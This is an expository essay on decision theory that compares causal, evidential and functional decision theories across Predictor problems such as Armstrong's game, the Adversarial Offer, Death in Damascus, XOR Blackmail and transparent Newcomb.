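A player must eventually say a word or leave, and if its reasons don't settle which, something else will. Causal theorists disagree about how to judge the result. Harper thought only the mixture is permissible, and that the agent will have "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Joyce allows the agent to pick any option that still has a positive credence, even one it knows it will regret. Arntzenius counts that regret against the option. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

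The player's earnings depend on whether the Predictor can foresee how the indecision ends. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, uses this point to answer Oesterheld and Conitzer. He agrees that deciding to buy a box in the Adversarial Offer would be a mistake, but he thinks deciding to refuse would be one too, and that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee which box the buyer will end up with, that box will be full at least half the time. The buyer then gains at least 50 cents on average, while followers of EDT refuse both boxes and get nothing. Likewise, if the Predictor in Armstrong's game can't foresee which word an undecided player will say, its accuracy for that player is only 1/2. A round is then worth 1 by the onlooker's calculation as well, and leaving would be a mistake.

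Schwarz thinks the buyer has no equilibrium if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends. He explains why in another blog post, *Dicing with death*. A state of indecision is stable only if none of the options looks better than the state itself. Normally the state's value is a weighted average of the options' values, so this condition holds when the options are equally good. But indecision may have a value of its own. For example, if being undecided caused the agent severe pain, choosing any option might be better than remaining undecided.

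Something similar happens in Armstrong's game when the Predictor is 95% accurate even about undecided players. An undecided player expects −0.8, since the Predictor has probably foreseen which word they will say. Yet the player's credence in each forecast is 1/2, so CDT's formula values saying "zero" outright at 1, saying "one" outright at 1, and leaving at 0. All three options look better than remaining undecided, so r = 1/2 is not an equilibrium after all. Since none of the options is ratifiable either, this form of CDT gives the player nothing to settle on.

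An undecided agent is open to further losses. In *Death in Damascus*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the man may buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. His credence that Death is in each city is 1/2, so he values the ticket at $5.50. Once he has chosen a city, he thinks he will almost certainly die, so he will sell the ticket back for a cent. Looking for a ratifiable choice does not help him, because neither city is ratifiable.

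Schwarz considers two responses to problems without an equilibrium. Decision theory may have no advice to give, or it may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. Such a rule could rank each state by its expected utility for an agent who is in it. In Armstrong's game, saying a word and remaining undecided would then each be worth −0.8, and leaving would be worth 0. A player who followed this rule would leave, even without believing that the forecast depended on their choice. They would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is stable and the extra rule doesn't apply.

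For a settled choice, this ranking matches EDT's, so a causal theorist would have to explain why an act's news value should matter when nothing is stable and be irrelevant otherwise. The rule also has a strange result in Borchert and Spencer's problem with two perfect Predictors. Nothing in that problem is stable, so the rule agrees with EDT and recommends paying $20 for an envelope that the agent could take for free. Two-boxers regard that kind of choice as irrational.

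### Tossing a coin

A player could also reduce the Predictor's accuracy to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin whose result the Predictor can't foresee. But a player who follows CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. If p is the player's credence that the forecast is "zero", the two words are worth 4p − 1 and 3 − 4p, and tossing the coin to choose between them is worth their average, which is 1. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the player is at best indifferent.

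Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that access to a coin doesn't protect every follower of orthodox CDT. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically obeys the theory and is still predictable. If box 1 always held an extra cent, a buyer might not face a tie. A causal theorist who requires ratifiable choices has a better answer, because tossing an unforeseeable coin to choose between the boxes is ratifiable and makes money on average.

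In Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), a merchant offers the man in Damascus a fair coin toss for a small fee. He goes to Aleppo if it lands heads and stays in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Using the coin reduces the man's chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2, so Ahmed thinks he should pay. By CDT's formula, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends the coin.

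Schwarz replies that the result depends on what Death can foresee. If d is the fee, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What Death can foresee | CDT, remaining undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better when Death can't foresee how indecision ends, and EDT does better only when Death can foresee that but not how the coin lands. In the second case, remaining undecided isn't stable, for the reason given above. Tossing the coin isn't stable either, because someone sure of tossing it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and could save the fee by going straight to one of them.

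Schwarz defends this result by supposing that the fee is the loss of both arms. A man about to give up his arms believes that he would have the same chance of survival if he walked to Aleppo and kept them. Followers of EDT answer that people who walk to Aleppo almost always die. Schwarz admits that deciding to toss the coin ranks highest among the unstable states.

Lu also defends CDT, using two examples about penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar, and using it is clearly sensible. In the second, a goalkeeper with the same record makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the kicker should not use the gadget this time, because nothing the kicker does can now affect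 which way the goalkeeper dives. But if the goalkeeper's record is reliable, kickers who choose for themselves score once in a hundred attempts, while a random kick would score half the time. Anyone who sides with Ahmed will want the gadget in both cases. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, who defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take Ahmed's example to show that CDT's account of what depends on what is incomplete.

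A seller can also discourage the buyer from using a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She may be able to predict the decision to toss a coin even if she can't predict how it will land. Against this seller, tossing the coin is no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure of doing so expects empty boxes and would rather leave. A CDT agent that thinks the seller expects a coin toss may therefore leave, but only because it thinks the boxes are probably empty. But as it becomes sure of leaving, it has reason to think the boxes are full.

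The seller can prevent even this by offering more money. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty. At least one box then has a 10% chance or more of being full, so if a full box holds $12, that box seems worth at least 20 cents more than its $1 price. The seller then needs a better Predictor, since he profits only if the box the buyer takes is full less than one time in twelve.

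In another version, the seller watches the buyer and empties the boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing a coin then causes the loss, so CDT advises against it, and a buyer who follows orthodox CDT goes back to choosing a box in a way the seller can predict. A causal theorist could reply that a rational buyer can always randomise in secret. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this amounts to denying that accurate Predictors are possible.

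### How accurate a Predictor can be

Ahmed's example requires Death to foresee how an undecided man breaks the tie, and Lu comes close to denying that Death could. Lu considers two ways he might do it. Death might fit a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but the man has never met Death before, so his ordinary habits may be a poor guide. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but Lu thinks the simulation would reach the point of indecision and go no further, because the man's final act will seem random even to himself.

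This argument doesn't distinguish what the man can foresee from what others can. An act that seems random to the agent may have causes that someone else can inspect, and a simulation could include the tie-breaker as well as the reasoning. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the agent is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows, so she can run it and see which box it takes, however it breaks ties. A causal theorist could insist that such a program is not really following CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory. They add that someone could in principle predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically by making an atom-by-atom copy of it.

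The evidence about people is weaker. The rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost must have won about 62% of the rounds that were not draws. It predicts each player's next move from earlier moves and data on other players. Its opponents wanted to be unpredictable and were free to randomise in their heads, so its success suggests that many people randomise badly. But it doesn't show that anyone could predict them with more than 75% accuracy, which is what it takes to make Armstrong's game a losing one.

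A less accurate Predictor could still make money by lowering the prize, as the seller in the Adversarial Offer can. If the Predictor were 62% accurate and the prize were 1.5 instead of 3, a follower of CDT would expect to gain at least 0.25 from the round but would lose 0.05 on average.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem could happen with present technology. In his version, a Predictor examines each participant, perhaps measuring height and head size, and may also know facts such as their age and school grades. It then fills the boxes, and the participant has ample time to think before choosing. Neal thinks statistical patterns would make these predictions accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, which at Newcomb's stakes requires only just over 50% accuracy. Armstrong's game would need much better predictions,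 and there is less reason to expect age or grades to reveal whether someone will say "zero" or "one".

Neal also distinguishes an outside observer's probability that the prediction is right from the participant's own. For the problem to work as intended, he requires the two to be equal or nearly equal. Nothing the participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is right given their choice, including private facts such as having hated a decision theory course or having just remembered an argument for two-boxing.

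This condition matters for anyone thinking of leaving Armstrong's game. Suppose a Predictor that works from people's habits has been right 95% of the time, mostly about players who said the first word that came to mind. A player who has changed its mind ten times has reason to think the 95% figure doesn't apply to it. If it puts the Predictor's accuracy in its own case close to 50%, it should play, and EDT would agree. The onlooker's figure gives the player a reason to leave only if the accuracy stays high given everything the player knows about its own deliberation.

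Neal thinks only a Predictor who simulates participants' thoughts could be almost perfect. If the simulation is conscious, as he thinks a functionalist should accept, a participant can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Taking one box may then cause the Predictor to put the million in it, so Neal concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing. If the Predictor runs several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

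A follower of CDT would not be persuaded to leave Armstrong's game by the same reasoning. Suppose the player doesn't know whether it is real or simulated, and cares only about what the real player wins. Let r now be its credence that its counterpart says "zero". If the player is real, saying "one" is worth 4r − 1, as before. If it is the simulation, saying "one" causes the forecast to be "one". The real player then gains 3 with probability r and loses 1 otherwise, so saying "one" is again worth 4r − 1. By the same calculation, "zero" is worth 3 − 4r in either role. One of the words is still worth at least 1, so the player stays in the game.

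## Evidential decision theory and the choice as evidence

A player that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can use the onlooker's figure in Armstrong's game. If it has no reason to think its own case is different, each word is worth 3 − 4q, so it leaves whenever the predictor's accuracy q is above 3/4.

The player has to check the Predictor's accuracy for each word separately. If the Predictor were right about 95% of the people who say "zero" but only 60% of those who say "one", then "one" would be worth 3 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6, and a follower of EDT would say it.

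Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that followers of EDT refuse both boxes in the Adversarial Offer because buying either one loses 25 cents on average.

Neither calculation has a premise about why the choice and the prediction match, so an agent can leave without believing that the prediction depends on its choice. But EDT treats all correlations alike, including the one between scholarship and the gene in Nozick's example, which makes it harder to say whether the agent's reason for leaving is good.

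The calculation also needs a credence conditional on an act the player may never perform. Such a credence is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, and can give strange results if the agent is almost certain. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An agent that is almost sure it will take the $1 must regard taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray. Taking the $100 then looks like a loss of $900, so a follower of EDT takes the $1, as it expected to.

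In Armstrong's game, the same effect could lead a player to play after all. Suppose the player is almost sure it will leave, and thinks it would say a word only through a slip that no Predictor could foresee. Saying a word then looks like a good bet. The player has a reason to leave only if it regards saying a word as a sign that it decided to play, and thinks the Predictor would have foreseen that decision.

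### The argument from riches

The best-known argument for EDT is that its followers end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box receive more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
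4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational.

Causal theorists can accept all four steps and reject the conclusion. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce developed this reply in 1999, and Spencer and Wells's point about the rooms is similar. On this view, one-boxers had better options than two-boxers but took the worse of the two options they had.

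The dispute is then about which people it is fair to compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents it as a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica accepts that long-run riches are evidence of rationality only if a person faces the same choice repeatedly and chooses the same way each time. Chloe objects that Erica is still comparing people who had different opportunities.

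Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. A Predictor could enrich everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this would not be a reason to choose alphabetically. But they think Newcomb's problem is fair, because the Predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides. Anyone can get the million by being predictably disposed to take one box.

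Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this dispute by separating two kinds of poor result. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem only misses a prize, and would refuse to pay more than $1,000 for the chance to play. A follower of CDT in the Adversarial Offer loses money he could have kept. The difference also matters in practice. People may ignore a theory's poor results in Newcomb's problem because they never expect to face it, but if an agent will voluntarily lose money to others, those others have a reason to set up the situation.

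This loss is harder to explain by unequal opportunities. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box is full, so everyone who receives the offer could gain $2. A causal theorist can still find fault with refusing, because if the seller foresaw the refusal, both boxes were full and buying either one would have gained $2. The person who refuses has also wasted a good opportunity by the standard Joyce applies to one-boxers.

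### A game in which EDT earns less

Weatherson thinks that followers of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches, because another game reverses the result. In this game, a Predictor first forecasts the player's whole strategy, meaning what the player would do if a fair coin landed heads and what it would do if the coin landed tails. The coin then lands, and only the player sees it. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and the Predictor tries to guess how the coin landed. The Predictor gains only by guessing correctly. The player receives the following amounts:

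| Coin | Player's choice | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, the player should say "Up", and the Predictor will expect this. The theories differ on what to do after tails. A player who follows EDT reasons that if they say "Down", the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and will infer that the coin landed tails, so they will get 44. If they say "Up", the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen "Up" after either result, so it learns nothing from the word and guesses at random. The player then expects 34, the average of 40 and 28, and so says "Down" instead.

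This choice is best after tails, but it lowers the player's payoff after heads. Because the player says "Up" only after heads, saying it reveals how the coin landed, and the player receives 40 instead of having a chance at 400. A follower of EDT therefore averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

Weatherson compares this with a version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow published in 2020, which in this game ranks the options by adding up their values under the two possible forecasts. After tails, "Up" is worth 34 if the Predictor forecast "Up" and 40 if it forecast "Down", because the Predictor would then wrongly infer heads. "Down" is worth 44 if the Predictor forecast "Down" and 22 if it forecast "Up", because it would then guess at random. The sums are 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down", so the player says "Up" after either result. The Predictor therefore learns nothing about the coin, and the player averages (40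 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

Not every version of CDT does so well. Arntzenius's and Johan Gustafsson's versions give the same advice as EDT in this game, and others permit either choice. Weatherson's point is about the argument from riches, and he does not claim that EDT is false. Replacing the 400 with a smaller positive number x changes neither theory's advice, but Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 whenever x is below 60. Which theory makes the player richer therefore depends on an amount that the player can win only after heads, when both theories recommend the same choice. Weatherson concludes that riches show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, which is a different question from what to do once the coin has landed.

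Players cannot leave the game in Weatherson's example, and a follower of EDT never loses anything in it. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's distinction between missing a prize and losing money, the follower misses a prize, as a two-boxer does. The example weakens the general claim that the theory whose followers end up richer is the rational one, but it does not show that a follower of EDT would give up money they could have kept.

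An earlier example by Ian Wells comes closer to showing this. In a two-stage game, a follower of EDT pays at the first stage to restrict its options at the second, because it expects that it would otherwise make a choice there that looks bad from the first stage. Ahmed called the comparison with CDT unfair, since followers of the two theories expect to choose differently and so begin with different evidence. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. Ahmed's objection would therefore rule out the argument from riches where its supporters most want to use it.

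### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

People who compare the theories' earnings seldom say exactly what they are comparing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes scoring each theory by the average utility it would bring if everyone followed it. A policy-maker who can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education, would look for the theory with the highest score.

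Sjölander describes the population with a structural model, a list of equations in which each variable is a function of its causes and an error term for everything else that affects it. Each full set of error terms represents one agent. In this model, EDT evaluates an act by the average utility of the people who in fact perform it, whereas CDT uses the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made everyone perform it. Sjölander adds a variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the agent's own beliefs about the model.

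He also introduces a third theory, personal decision theory, which tells each agent to choose the act that would be best for that agent. EDT and CDT, as he defines them, both use averages over a population. Suppose 60% of people would be happy only if they smoked, and the other 40% only if they didn't. If everyone followed CDT and knew these figures, they would all smoke, and 60% would be happy. If everyone followed personal decision theory and knew which group they were in, they would all be happy.

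Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, and that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct beliefs about whatever they should maximise under their theory. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads people to choose. The first assumption is very demanding for personal decision theory, because agents must know what every available act would bring them. In Armstrong's game, a player with this knowledge would know the forecast, say the other word, and win 3 every time, so no Predictor could be accurate about such players.

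The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the Predictor can detect the effects of an agent's theory, for example in eye movements or neural activity. Changing the theory then changes the forecast as well as the act. Let Δ be the rise in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that the Predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. CDT and personal decision theory then score higher than EDT only if Δ is less than the small sum divided by the large one. At the usual stakes this ratio is 1,000/1,000,000, so EDT scores higher if Δ is more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the Predictor uses only facts that the change of theory doesn't affect, such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT scores higher.

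The same test applies to Armstrong's game, where a population that leaves earns 0. If the forecasts depend only on age and schooling, followers of CDT who know which forecast is more common will all say the other word and earn at least 1 on average. But if the Predictor can detect the effects of their theory and remains 95% accurate about them, they will lose 0.8 per round. In that case, the policy-maker has a reason to teach people to leave, which requires only an ordinary causal link from the teaching to the forecast.

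The player can't use the policy-maker's reason directly. By the time the player has to speak, its decision theory has already had any effect it will have on the forecast, and a causal theorist will say that only the act remains to be chosen. Followers of EDT can still cite the correlation between their choice and the forecast, so their reason for leaving depends on whether correlation is enough to justify the choice.

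### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT is similar to Nozick's example of the scholar's gene. In one version of the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of getting the cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

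Suppose the agent believes that 99% of smokers have the lesion and 99% of non-smokers do not. EDT values smoking at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 and not smoking at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so the agent gives up smoking. These are the same figures as for taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem. But giving up doesn't protect the agent, who either already has the lesion or doesn't. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider whether the same charge applies to EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem.

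Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems differ despite having the same figures. A CDT agent would gladly make a binding promise to take a single box if it could do so before the Predictor's forecast, because the promise would help cause the Predictor to fill the box. It would refuse to make a binding promise never to smoke, even before any cancer develops, because it would lose the pleasure of smoking without changing its chance of cancer. EDT's formula cannot represent this difference.

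The usual defence of EDT comes from Ellery Eells. He argues that the lesion can affect the agent's decision only by affecting its desires or beliefs, and that a reflective agent can notice these before it chooses. If the agent feels a strong craving for a cigarette, the craving is evidence of the lesion, but once the agent has taken it into account, smoking adds no further evidence. EDT then recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because the agent can feel an effect of the lesion.

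Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works here and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. It requires agents who do not know their own desires, and a correlation that would disappear in a population that followed EDT, since nobody in it would smoke, with or without the lesion.

The tickle defence can prevent EDT from recommending that the player leave. Suppose the Predictor in Armstrong's game works only by detecting which word the player is inclined to say, and the player notices an inclination towards "zero". Its credence that the forecast is "zero" is now 0.95 whichever word it says. EDT therefore values "one" at 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 = 2.8, and the player stays in the game. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can likewise produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends leaving only if the Predictor also foresees what players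 do after they notice their inclinations, which is close to the condition Neal sets for Newcomb's problem.

### A letter about termites

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a different example, XOR Blackmail, because self-knowledge does not help EDT in it. The example is from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate Predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter. The Predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. In the letter, the Predictor explains this rule and asks for the $1,000.

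Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the Predictor is never wrong. The results of the two possible policies are as follows.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The chance of termites is 1% under either policy, so termites cost the homeowner $10,000 on average. A homeowner whose policy is to pay also has a 99% chance of losing another $1,000, which adds $990 to the average loss.

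Once the letter has arrived, a follower of EDT pays. She expects to lose $1,000 if she pays, because the rule then implies that she has no termites, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, because it then implies that she has them. She would pay any demand below $1,000,000, so the sender could ask for far more. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on the termites, and FDT also recommends refusing.

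The tickle defence doesn't stop the homeowner from paying. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she may know all her desires and still pay, because the correlation between refusing and having termites comes from the rule for sending the letter. If she is sure in advance that she will pay, she infers from the letter that she has no termites, but she still pays because she associates refusing with an infested house.

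A supporter of EDT could answer with the argument from riches. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out everyone who received no letter, including the payers with termites and the refusers without them. Among all homeowners, the refusers are richer. Before the letter came, a follower of EDT would agree, since she would value a policy of refusing at $990 more than a policy of paying.

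XOR Blackmail is therefore a more serious problem for EDT than Weatherson's game. The homeowner hands over money she could have kept, and someone else profits from her predictable choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's practical point against CDT also applies to EDT here, since a sender who knows that she follows EDT has a reason to write to her.

Under EDT, paying the sender and leaving Armstrong's game have the same justification, because each is better news than its alternative. But across all the cases that might arise, only leaving is a good policy. At an accuracy of 0.95, a policy of leaving saves the player 0.8 per round, while a policy of paying costs the homeowner $990 and leaves the rate of infestation at 1%. An agent that chose by comparing policies could leave the game and refuse to pay the sender, but it would have to refuse even after receiving the letter, which is strong evidence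 that people who refuse have termites.

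## Functional and logical decision theories

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) leaves Armstrong's game and refuses to pay the sender of the termite letter. It makes both decisions by considering which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. A decision procedure is the process that turns an agent's beliefs and aims into a choice, and FDT treats it as a mathematical function that the agent's brain or hardware computes. Others can compute the same function, and a Predictor who has modelled the agent accurately has already done so.

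FDT is one of the logical decision theories. The simplest case for these theories is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who know that they reason in the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. A follower of FDT considers which choice their shared reasoning should lead to. If it leads to cooperation, each gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates.

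Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent facing a Predictor is in much the same position, because an accurate model of the agent is like a twin inside the Predictor's mind. Causal theorists object that the forecast is already fixed and only the act is open. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that holding the forecast fixed means imagining that the act changes while the function that produces it does not. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. On their view, an agent that imagines choosing differently should also imagine a different output everywhere else its procedure runs.

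### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. In their example, two calculators work out the same sum. If someone tampers with one screen so that it displays 3159, the other still displays 7336. But if we suppose that the sum had a different answer, we must suppose that both displays would be different. CDT treats a change of choice like the tampering, while FDT treats it like a change in the answer.

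Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the displays can match even if the calculators have no common origin. Two civilisations on different sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. The possibility that a cosmic ray corrupts one of the displays weakens the connection but doesn't remove it. Causal dependence, like that of the scribe's copy on the calculator's answer, counts as a special case of this connection.

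FDT requires an agent to reason from impossible suppositions. The sum of 6288 and 1048 could not have been anything but 7336, and a fixed procedure that outputs "leave" for a given input could not have output "zero" for it. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and they have no agreed theory of how to reason from them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians can sensibly discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. FDT doesn't involve signals that travel backwards in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as abstract objects.

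They also tried to avoid the difficulty by having the agent imagine using a different procedure, instead of imagining that its actual procedure gave a different output. This doesn't help, because the Predictor has modelled the actual procedure. The agent would have to suppose that the model behaved like the replacement, and so imagine a different output from its actual procedure after all. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT needs an account of when two procedures are similar, because a Predictor's model may be good without being an exact copy. Critics go further and deny that a past forecast can depend on a present choice in this way.

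### The rule, step by step

Let x be what the agent has observed, and let F(x) be the output of its decision procedure for that input. FDT ranks the possible outputs by

W(a) = Σ P(s | do(F(x) = a)) × u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the utility of the result if the output is a and the state of the world is s. The only new symbol is "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He used it with causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To carry out a "do", one sets a node to a chosen value, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates everything that its outgoing arrows lead to. Everything else stays the same.

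CDT can use the same formula but set the node for the physical act instead of F(x). No arrow leads from the act to the forecast, so the credence about the forecast doesn't change, and the result is the formula for U given earlier. The graph for FDT adds a node for the procedure's output, with arrows to everything that computes or models the procedure.

In Armstrong's game, the player applies the rule as follows:

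1. It draws a graph with arrows from F(x) to the word it says and to the forecast. Further arrows lead from the word and the forecast to the payoff.
2. It sets F(x) to "zero". The word is then "zero", and the forecast is "zero" with probability q and "one" with probability 1 − q.
3. It calculates the expected payoff, which is the onlooker's figure of 3 − 4q.
4. It does the same for "one", which is also worth 3 − 4q, and for leaving, which is worth 0.
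5. It chooses the output with the highest value.

If the Predictor is 95% accurate, saying either word has an expected value of −0.8, so the player leaves. If the accuracy is below 75%, the player says a word.

The Adversarial Offer works in the same way. If the buyer's procedure outputs "box 1", there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted this and left box 1 empty. Buying it therefore loses 25 cents on average. Buying box 2 loses the same amount, and refusing loses nothing, so the buyer refuses.

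Under FDT, leaving remains the best choice after the player has decided to leave, which isn't true under CDT. Even if an FDT agent is sure that it will leave, it evaluates saying "zero" by supposing that its procedure had output "zero", in which case the Predictor would probably have forecast that word. Saying "zero" is therefore still worth −0.8. Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning to explain why a one-boxer who is nearly certain that the million is in the box still has no reason to take both boxes.

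FDT also avoids EDT's difficulty with acts that an agent is almost sure it won't perform. The player's credence that it will say "zero" doesn't affect the value of setting F(x) to "zero", so the player doesn't have to treat saying it as evidence of some unforeseeable slip.

### Which correlations count

FDT's advice depends on where the arrows are. In Nozick's example of the scholar's gene, no arrow leads from the son's decision procedure to his father's identity, so the son can choose an academic career without worrying about what the choice reveals about who his father is. FDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason. It can therefore recommend leaving Armstrong's game without recommending that people give up harmless pleasures because of what they might indicate.

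A follower of FDT may also stay in a game that the Predictor usually wins. Suppose the Predictor runs a model of the player's procedure with probability m, and otherwise forecasts the word that the player said most often as a child. The player's present procedure has no influence on the childhood record. Let p be its credence that the record points to "zero". Then

W("zero") = −m + (1 − m)(3 − 4p)

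W("one") = −m + (1 − m)(4p − 1).

These add up to 2 − 4m, so at least one of the words is worth 1 − 2m or more. If m is below 1/2, the player therefore says a word, even if the Predictor has been right about 95% of other people. The player thinks it can beat the childhood record by saying the other word, much as a follower of CDT thinks it can beat any forecast. So FDT recommends leaving because of a good record only if that record comes largely from modelling the procedure the player is now using.

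It isn't always clear how to draw the graph. *Cheating Death in Damascus* considers a version of Egan's assassin case in which one person in five has a brain lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% are willing to shoot a despot, but their hands shake and they always miss. Only 10% of the others are willing to shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10 and a miss costs 30. Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −17. But one way of drawing FDT's graph has no arrow between the procedure's output and the lesion. On that graph, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever the output controls the act, so FDT recommends it.

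Another of Egan's cases looks similar. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Here Levinstein and Soares do draw an arrow from the procedure to the trait, because they think being a psychopath is partly a matter of what one would do in such situations. FDT then advises against pressing. They accept that one could also draw the graph the other way. Pearl developed methods for finding causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for the arrows that FDT adds. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

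### Choosing against what one can see

FDT's advice is most controversial when the agent already knows what the Predictor has done. Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem is the original with both boxes transparent. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. If the agent sees two full boxes, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since the agent can see that this yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

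FDT recommends taking only box B. Its graph has separate nodes for what the procedure outputs on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. When the agent sees a full box, it sets the first of these nodes, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the box was empty. If the Predictor is 99% accurate, the two possible outputs have these values:

- Take only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The second term covers a mistaken forecast, after which the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000.
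- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Schwarz describes the opposing view that taking both boxes guarantees someone $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one, even though almost all one-boxers get $1 million and most two-boxers get only $1,000.

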